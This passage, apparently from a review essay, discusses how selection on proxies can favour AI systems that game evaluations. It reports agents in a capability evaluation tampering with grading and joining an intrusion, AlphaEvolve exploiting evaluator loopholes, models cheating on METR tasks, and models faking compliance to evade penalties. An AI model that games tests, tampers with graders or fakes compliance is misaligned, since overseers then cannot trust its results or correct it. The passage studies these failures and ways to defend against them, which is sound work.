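Harris tentatively proposes basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. If no human opinion affects a program's fitness, misleading people no longer helps it reproduce. He cautions that this would not eliminate reward hacking.

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) shows how much harm an automatic test can miss. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with an effect on the model's test score and a true value to the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative value, although nobody in the simulation intends to deceive anyone.

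When score and value are unrelated, a quarter of beliefs are deceptive at the start and an average of 34.7% are deceptive after selection. With a perfect correlation, the share after selection falls to zero, and the average true value rises from about −0.03 to 0.40. The final test scores are between 0.39 and 0.43 at every correlation, so someone who saw only those scores couldn't tell a harmful population from a useful one.

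Eicher then drew beliefs from three clusters, one of which combined high scores with negative value. When this cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 31.8% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The gap between these figures overstates the effect of selection, because some beliefs from the other clusters also scored well and did harm. In the later simulations, deception fell significantly without a loss in test scores only when the models could mutate, the evaluator improved and the test changed over time, and a fixed objective test does not meet the last two conditions.

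Programs may also attack the test itself. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a capability evaluation at OpenAI in which much of the activity of about 1,200 agents was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the company Hugging Face. These agents weren't competing to leave descendants, so the case doesn't test Harris's model, but it shows that replacing human graders with software can move the problem to the software.

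Objective criteria are most useful when the task is what people want done and cheating is hard, as with a mathematical proof that a separate program can check. For most other goals, an objective test is another proxy for what people want.

### When people and programs respond to each other

Harris's model leaves out communication between programs, alliances and competition between lineages, and any way for programs and people to respond to each other's behaviour. A program can't change how it designs successors in response to the rest of the population. The tree also excludes recombination, though the Mendel Gödel Machine already lets agents adapt ideas from other lineages. Because each program's fitness is fixed, the model can't represent conflicts like those between hens in a cage.

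Lo and Zhao's model includes one of these missing pieces, the effect of people's responses on how well programs reproduce. An *aligned* copy of an AI system uses some of its resources to help people, while a *self-directed* copy uses all of them to replicate itself. Copies in a lineage share the same model and computers, so they may all fail together. People can then restore copies, and may favour those that helped them.

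A made-up example shows why helping can pay. In a normal period, each self-directed copy becomes 2 and each aligned copy becomes 1.5. One period in five brings a failure that leaves 0.1 of each self-directed copy, while people restore the aligned copies in full. If a fraction a of a lineage is aligned, its long-run growth rate is

(2 − 0.5a)^0.8 × (0.1 + 0.9a)^0.2

| Share of aligned copies | Average growth over one period | Long-run growth rate |
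|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.62 | 1.10 |
| 71% | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 1.40 | 1.38 |

Self-directed copies have the highest immediate fitness, meaning they do best on average over a single period. But a lineage made up only of them loses too much in each failure, and the lineage exponent is highest when about 71% of the copies are aligned.

The advantage disappears if self-directed copies recover too easily. In the example, once at least half of each self-directed copy survives a failure, the best share of aligned copies is zero. Self-directed copies could reach that level by learning to repair themselves or because people restore them by mistake. Lo and Zhao find similar thresholds. They add that a growing AI population can stretch people's limited capacity to restore it, and that people may stop checking which copies deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit.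 Even where selection keeps some aligned behaviour, there may be too little of it for the human population to survive.

Punishing bad behaviour works only within limits. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours real compliance when penalties are strong enough to deter self-direction, but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control becomes more attractive. This can happen if evaluators sometimes punish honest programs by mistake. Suppose the costs are as follows, where P is the penalty:

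- **Open self-direction** costs nothing but brings a 60% chance of punishment, for an expected cost of 0.6P.
- **Real compliance** costs 2, with a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, for a total of 2 + 0.1P.
- **Faked compliance** costs 3, with a 2% chance of punishment, for a total of 3 + 0.02P.

Real compliance is a program's best option only when P is between 4 and 12.5. Above that range, a harsher penalty strengthens selection for faking compliance. Compliance may also fade once people lift the restrictions, because selection will again favour whatever reproduces best.

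### Bred programs and wild ones

Researchers also debate which traits such selection would favour. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, differ in how much they spread, and pass on their features. Natural selection usually produces selfish organisms, and Hendrycks expects competing companies and governments to adopt agents that deceive and seek power because those agents are effective. He calls a trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

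Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dog breeding meets the same three conditions. Breeders who remove aggressive dogs produce meek ones, so the result depends on who does the selecting and what they want. Market competition can also favor safety. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become safer because passengers and regulators demand it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduced and competed without human control could become very dangerous.

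Harris's model describes breeding, because people control fitness. It supports Boudry and Friederich to the extent that the population ends up with whatever people reward, but people may unknowingly reward deception. Boudry and Friederich answer a version of this objection by saying that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection is circular. In Harris's model, though, a program needs no motive to deceive, because any feature that misleads evaluators will spread if it brings in more computing time.

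They also argue that the deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a better objection to Harris, whose evaluators never change how they allocate resources. The disagreement is then about whether evaluators can detect deception and respond before it spreads.

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. They argue in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss rare failures. For example, a system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure.

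In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will select on outward behaviour, but points out that dog breeders did so for millennia. He also argues that a deployed language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. That may be true of many current models, but if people decide which model to copy or develop further by how helpful it seemed, misleading them does affect its spread.

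Rana and Singh (2026) say in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. For instance, a company might approve each new model but let its agents copy themselves between servers, and it isn't obvious which category that belongs in.

Boudry and Friederich think even programs outside human control might escape blind selection by planning their own evolution. Harris's single line of successors is the extreme case, since selection can't act without rivals. But his example also shows that such a lineage can get worse at every step. Whether it improves depends entirely on how well each program designs the next.

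## Testing and revising a proxy when the target is hidden

A designer who can't observe the target still has to find out whether a rising score reflects progress toward it. The first evidence often comes from looking at the highest scorers. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would learn to walk, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies and got their speed by falling over, according to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018). Sims solved this by letting each creature topple and settle before he measured its speed.

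Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump. He first rewarded the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started lowest. Some of the new winners were long poles with a large head, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air. The revision didn't fix the original flaw, because creatures could still score well by being tall instead of jumping.

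In another case, researchers gave a program that repairs software a faulty sorting routine. Their tests checked only whether the output was in order, so the "repaired" routine passed by always returning an empty list. A geophysics search looked for underground rock layouts that would explain the echoes of controlled explosions. It found layouts that scored very well on a standard criterion, but an expert said nobody with the smallest experience of such data could accept them. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows how varied such failures are but not how common. It also includes only failures that somebody noticed.

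### Loopholes, cheating and faulty tests

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, also relies on an automatic evaluator to score programs. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied it to 67 mathematical problems. They observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the evaluation instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, the function −sin²(10πx) is zero at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but negative in between, so an evaluator that checked only those points would wrongly accept it as nonnegative.

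A search can also miss the target without exploiting a loophole. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a square grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. The team's prompt asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked for all grid sizes, but the search selected programs by their scores, and the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for every perfect square, but only for some of the other sizes.

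How an evaluation scores cheating can greatly change its result. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider either figure robust.

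Tests can also reject good work. In an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%, so an agent that solved every task correctly might score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a higher score could partly reflect memory. Selecting agents on such a benchmark favours those that happen to match the faulty tests or remember the answers.

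### Drugs that improved the measure and increased deaths

When the outcome patients care about takes a long time to appear, medical researchers have long used a *surrogate endpoint*, a measurement that stands in for that outcome, as blood pressure stands in for strokes. People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It admitted only patients whose irregular beats had already responded to a drug, then randomly assigned them to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

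Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heart rhythms | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed irregular beats, yet patients who took them died more than twice as often as those who didn't. The original correlation was real, but it came from patients who weren't taking the drugs. Irregular beats may be a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them would not repair the damage. The drugs could also cause dangerous rhythms.

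Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already proposed a criterion for when a surrogate is good enough. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. The central condition is

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Patients with the same surrogate result should have the same risk of the outcome, whichever treatment they receive. Suppose 4% of patients with irregular heartbeats die, compared with 2% of patients without them. If a drug stops irregular heartbeats in 80% of patients and a placebo stops them in 20%, the predicted death rates based on the surrogate are 2.4% on the drug and 3.6% on the placebo. But if the drug also adds 5 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it, the true rate on the drug is 7.4%, while the placebo rate is still 3.6%. Among patients whose irregular heartbeats have stopped, 7% die on the drug and 2% on the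 placebo, so the surrogate does not meet the criterion.

Testing a surrogate against Prentice's criterion still requires data on the target, such as counts of deaths. The criterion shows what those data should look like if the surrogate is sound. A surrogate that passes for one drug may fail for another that works differently.

A surrogate can mislead even if a drug has no side effects. Suppose raising some measurement by one unit lengthens life by 1 day in most patients and by 10 days in a vulnerable minority. A drug raises it by one unit in 60 ordinary patients and lowers it by one unit in 40 vulnerable ones. The average measurement rises by 0.2, but average life falls by 3.4 days, even though a higher measurement is good for every patient. Tyler VanderWeele discusses this possibility, alongside side effects and confounding, in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013).

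### Combining short-term measures into an index

Economists face the same delay when they want to know how a training programme affects earnings many years later. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) use older records to fit a formula that predicts the late result from several early ones, then apply it to everyone in a new experiment. The difference in average prediction between the treated and control groups estimates the long-term effect.

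Suppose older records show that having a job after one year predicts $8,000 more in annual earnings a decade later, and having a certificate predicts $3,000 more. A new programme raises first-year employment by 10 percentage points and certificates by 20. The index predicts a gain of 0.1 × $8,000 + 0.2 × $3,000 = $1,400 a year per person.

This is correct only if the programme affects later earnings entirely through the early measures. If it also teaches a skill that raises earnings after five years, the index misses that benefit. The relation between early and late results must also be the same in the new experiment as in the older records. If the programme gives certificates to everyone who attends, it still gets the $600 credit for them, even though they no longer show that anyone has learned anything.

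Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of data. Employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years. The estimate also had a 35% smaller standard error than one based on the nine-year results, because it left out later fluctuations unrelated to the programme.

That experiment tested the index on a programme that had been running without it. A stricter test would pay programmes according to their index and check whether it still predicted earnings. The assumption about causal paths is particularly doubtful in an open-ended search, whose purpose is to find routes that nobody has listed.

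### What each response needs and how it fails

Designers have several other ways to test or limit a proxy. All of them need some information that the proxy itself doesn't contain:

| Response | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Tasks that the search has never used | Repeated use makes them part of the search |
| Several proxies at once | Measures with different errors | All the measures may share a flaw |
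| Delayed outcomes | Time, and records of which version did what | Harm comes first, or the agent has changed by then |
| Stopping early | A limit on how far the proxy departs from the target | A limit that is too low gives no guarantee, and a cautious one wastes gains |
| Tracking correlation | True scores for a sample of candidates | Small samples miss rare harms |
| Evolving evaluators | A fixed set of trusted judgements | The new evaluators inherit errors in those judgements |

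Held-out tests are the most common response. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) used three increasingly expensive measures to improve a coding agent. A language model compared versions of the agent in pairs, at about 4 cents per comparison. Promising versions attempted 50 tasks from the Polyglot benchmark, which cost about $6 in one setup. They used the full set of 225 tasks for the final check.

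In one search, the score on the 50 tasks rose from 16% to 38%, a gain of 22 percentage points. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 31.1% for the final agent, a gain half as large. One would expect such a gap from choosing the best of many versions on a small test. The full-benchmark score probably still overstates the final agent's ability a little, because the benchmark includes the 50 tasks used in the search.

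A held-out test also becomes less reliable as a designer reuses it to choose among agents. Suppose 20 agents each have a true success rate of 50%, and a designer tests them all on the same 100 held-out tasks. The highest score will be about 59% on average, purely by luck. If the designer had chosen one agent beforehand and tested only that one, its expected score would have been 50%.

Candidates may also behave differently in a test than elsewhere. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop his digital organisms from evolving faster replication by testing each mutant in isolation and removing any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always supplied the same inputs and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. He then varied the inputs, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the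 tasks that sped up replication, so some of them passed the test. The problem ended when he measured replication in the main environment and compared each organism with its ancestors.

Using several proxies helps most when their errors are independent. In the earlier model with normal distributions, selecting the best of 100 candidates on one proxy gave an expected target value of 1.77. Selecting on the average of four such proxies would give 2.24 if their errors were independent. If half of each proxy's error variance came from a source they all shared, four proxies would give 1.97, and adding more would never raise this above 2.05. Krcah's two measures of jumping also had a shared source of error.

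Using several proxies can also protect against rare faults. If a fault inflates one proxy for one candidate in 1,000, and an independent fault does the same to a second proxy, both scores are inflated for only one candidate in a million. A designer who ranks candidates by the lower of their two scores will rarely choose one because of a fault. Averaging the scores would not give this protection, since one enormous score can dominate the average.

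Waiting for delayed outcomes avoids many of these problems, but the system being measured may no longer exist when the results arrive. If an agent rewrites itself every week and the outcome takes a year to appear, the result applies to a version from 52 rewrites earlier. It can still show whether the process that produced the later versions is worth continuing. CAST also shows the harm that waiting can do, because doctors had already given the drugs to many patients before the trial measured their effect on deaths.

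### Stopping before the target can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) gives a rule for when to stop optimising a proxy. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. Each reward function corresponds to the direction in which its reward rises fastest. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, like a cut diamond but usually in many more dimensions.

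Training on the proxy starts inside this shape and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90° apart. When training reaches a face, it cannot go straight ahead, so it follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward's, in which case the true reward begins to fall.

Suppose the designer knows that the two directions differ by at most θ. If training is moving at an angle φ from the proxy's direction, it could be moving at an angle of up to φ + θ from the true one. The true reward can't fall as long as φ + θ is no more than 90°, which is the same as

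cos φ ≥ sin θ

The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement, as a share of the fastest possible gain, so the designer can calculate it without seeing the true reward. If θ is 30°, sin θ is 0.5, and training should stop when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest rate. At φ = 50° the share is 0.64 and training can continue, but at φ = 70° it is 0.34 and the true reward might already be falling.

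Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated worlds. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments without the rule, and never fell with it. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In about four-fifths of the experiments there was no fall to prevent, so the rule could only reduce the reward or leave it unchanged. The rule makes most sense where a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

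The rule also depends on the angle θ, which the researchers could calculate exactly because they had built both rewards themselves. If a designer assumes 30° when the real angle is 60°, the guarantee no longer holds, and the result may be as bad as if training had never stopped. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expensive evaluations, such as expert judgements. These evaluations need not cover every policy, but they require some access to the target.

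### Tracking the correlation during training

A designer who has true scores for some candidates can check whether the proxy still tracks those scores as training continues. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this in *Better Call Reward* while training a language model on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded the model for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correctness. They also gave each response a true score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, but didn't use it in training.

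The proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Its correlation with the true score stayed close to zero throughout, so a designer tracking that correlation would have seen the problem early on. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the model gave usable answers to only 10.9% of the questions after training, down from 90% before. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, which cut off the last line, where the answer belonged.

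The average true score barely reflected this collapse. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it got 7.2% right and about 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.03. Because a missing answer counted as zero, a model that almost never answered scored nearly as well as one that was right slightly more often than it was wrong. A designer watching only this average would have missed the problem, but counting the answers would have revealed it.

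Sahoo and Shenk also checked whether the citations had a plausible format. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers passed, but the check didn't establish whether the cases existed. Like the reward, it measured only surface features of the text, so it couldn't detect a model that had learned to imitate them.

In the model with two normal distributions, the correlation falls while the expected target keeps rising, so a falling correlation is not always a reason to stop. The designer should also track the average target value. Both estimates need enough samples. With 100 true scores, a measured correlation of zero is uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction. Showing with 95% confidence that a harmful outcome occurs in no more than 1% of cases takes 299 checks with no failures.

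### Evaluators that change with the agents

The Huxley-Gödel Machine and its relatives keep their tests fixed. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluators evolve too. The name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. The system divides the search into periods:

1. During a period, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents, for example by accepting or rejecting the papers they write.
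2. Meanwhile, the search also produces new evaluators and tests them on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with trusted labels. For papers, these labels are real decisions to accept or reject work by people.
3. At the end of the period, a new evaluator takes over only if it does better on the anchor.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and gradually scores agents again.

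The system ranks evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, set so that the true accuracy should exceed it with 95% probability. An evaluator that is right on 80 of 100 examples therefore ranks above one that is right on 9 of 10, with an estimate of 73% rather than 64%. If every estimate is within 3 percentage points of the evaluator's real score on the anchor, a replacement can be at most 6 points worse than the evaluator it replaces.

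A smaller experiment shows why replacement might be needed. When the reviewer stayed fixed, it eventually accepted all 75 papers used to score the best writer, so a better writer could not have scored higher. When the reviewer changed but the system kept the old scores, outdated evidence accumulated until replacements stopped.

In the main experiment, four automated reviewers judged 100 papers from each writer. On average, they accepted 21.8% of the papers by a writer that had evolved under a fixed reviewer, and 38.8% of those by a writer that had evolved with changing reviewers at a similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the second writer, but its inclusion doesn't explain the difference, since the averages without it would be 25.7% and 42.0%. However, no human expert read the papers, and the strictest reviewer accepted only 1% of the first writer's papers and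 2% of the second's.

The papers in the anchor were written by people, but the reviewers also had to judge machine-written papers. The reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators was the most accurate on human papers, judging 88% of them correctly. It accepted 45% of the human papers but between 64% and 86% of the machine-written ones. In response, Iacob and colleagues collected the machine-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both human and machine-written papers, but it judged only 80% of the human papers correctly.

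Iacob and colleagues describe this as correcting a bias, and it may be. But equal acceptance rates would be right only if the two sets of papers were equally good, and nobody checked whether they were. The new reviewers also got credit for rejecting any paper in the collection, including any that deserved to be accepted. The human decisions in the anchor are the main safeguard against writers and reviewers ending up on something like the proxy treadmill.

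The results were more mixed for mathematical proofs. The best prover that evolved with changing graders averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people. Without the grader from its own search, the evolved prover averaged 4.03 and the human-designed one 4.08. The evolved prover also wrote fewer complete proofs (48.3% earned full marks, compared with 55.0%), so someone who needs complete proofs would prefer the human-designed one.

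An evolving evaluator can also serve as an extra proxy where an objective test exists. On DeepSWE, a set of software tasks, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 75.0% to 82.1%. There were only 28 held-out tasks, so this means 23 solved with the reviewer and 21 without. On 166 Polyglot tasks, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks. Either difference could easily be due to chance.

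### Every check is another proxy

A held-out test, a panel of reviewers and an anchor are themselves proxies, so a designer who demands a perfect check before trusting any proxy won't find one. The anchor for papers records what reviewers decided, and reviewers sometimes reject good work. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can drift if the anchor is poor, and that a good anchor holds them to its own standard, so the system can't learn from it to recognise quality that the original reviewers missed. Even the death count in CAST didn't measure the surviving patients' quality of life.

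Mathematics comes closest to ending the regress. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets over finite number systems, scoring each construction on many examples. For a construction in three dimensions, a second AI system then derived a formula and a proof, and a third put the proof into a form that a computer could verify. The proofs in four and five dimensions were too difficult to convert this way, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

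Computer verification shows that a statement follows from its assumptions, but people still have to decide whether it is the statement they wanted. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another account of work with AlphaEvolve, also leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the intended problem and to supply the proofs.

Sometimes a designer can make a weaker claim that the evidence fully supports. Georgiev and colleagues also searched for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. They estimate the volume of their best object at 1.84, but their calculations guarantee only that it is at least 1.81. That is enough to support their belief that the new object is larger than the two earlier candidates, whose volumes they put at about 1.74 and 1.77.

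An imperfect check can still be useful if its errors differ from the proxy's and it is seldom used to select candidates. A designer who uses an expert's opinion to choose among 10,000 candidates will tend to pick ones the expert overrates. If the expert sees only the finalist and can reject it, there is little chance for the search to favor candidates that benefit from the expert's mistakes. Designers therefore have reason to use easily measured proxies often and keep the most trusted check for a few decisions. But each time the designer changes the search in response to a rejection and tries again, the check becomes less independent.

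### What a few measurements of the target can buy

Measuring the target in a few candidates can recover much of what a proxy loses. In the model with normal distributions, measuring the target in all 100 candidates would raise the winner's expected value from 1.77 to 2.51. If the designer can measure it in only ten, taking the ten with the highest proxy scores and choosing the best of those by the target gives about 2.4.

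The same shortlist offers some protection against faulty scores. Suppose again that a fault adds 20 points to one candidate in 1,000. In a search through 1,000 candidates, usually one or two with the fault will be at the top, and measuring the target will expose them. In a search through 100,000, about 100 candidates will have the fault, and they will fill the shortlist. The designer can then only choose the best of these, but the measurements will show that candidates with scores above 20 have ordinary target values. The designer can look for the fault, correct the proxy and search again.

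It also helps to measure some candidates with middling or low proxy scores. Otherwise, the designer can't discover that the proxy rejects good candidates, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified did. A random sample of rejected candidates would reveal this error if it were common, but would probably miss one outstanding candidate that was wrongly rejected.

The designer can also use measurements of the target to estimate the angle for the stopping rule, check whether an index still predicts the late outcome, anchor new evaluators, or decide when to replace an incomplete proxy instead of updating it again. But a measurement is out of date once the search moves to candidates unlike those already measured. This keeps happening in an open-ended search, so the designer has to reserve part of the budget for new measurements instead of spending it all on validating the proxy at the start.
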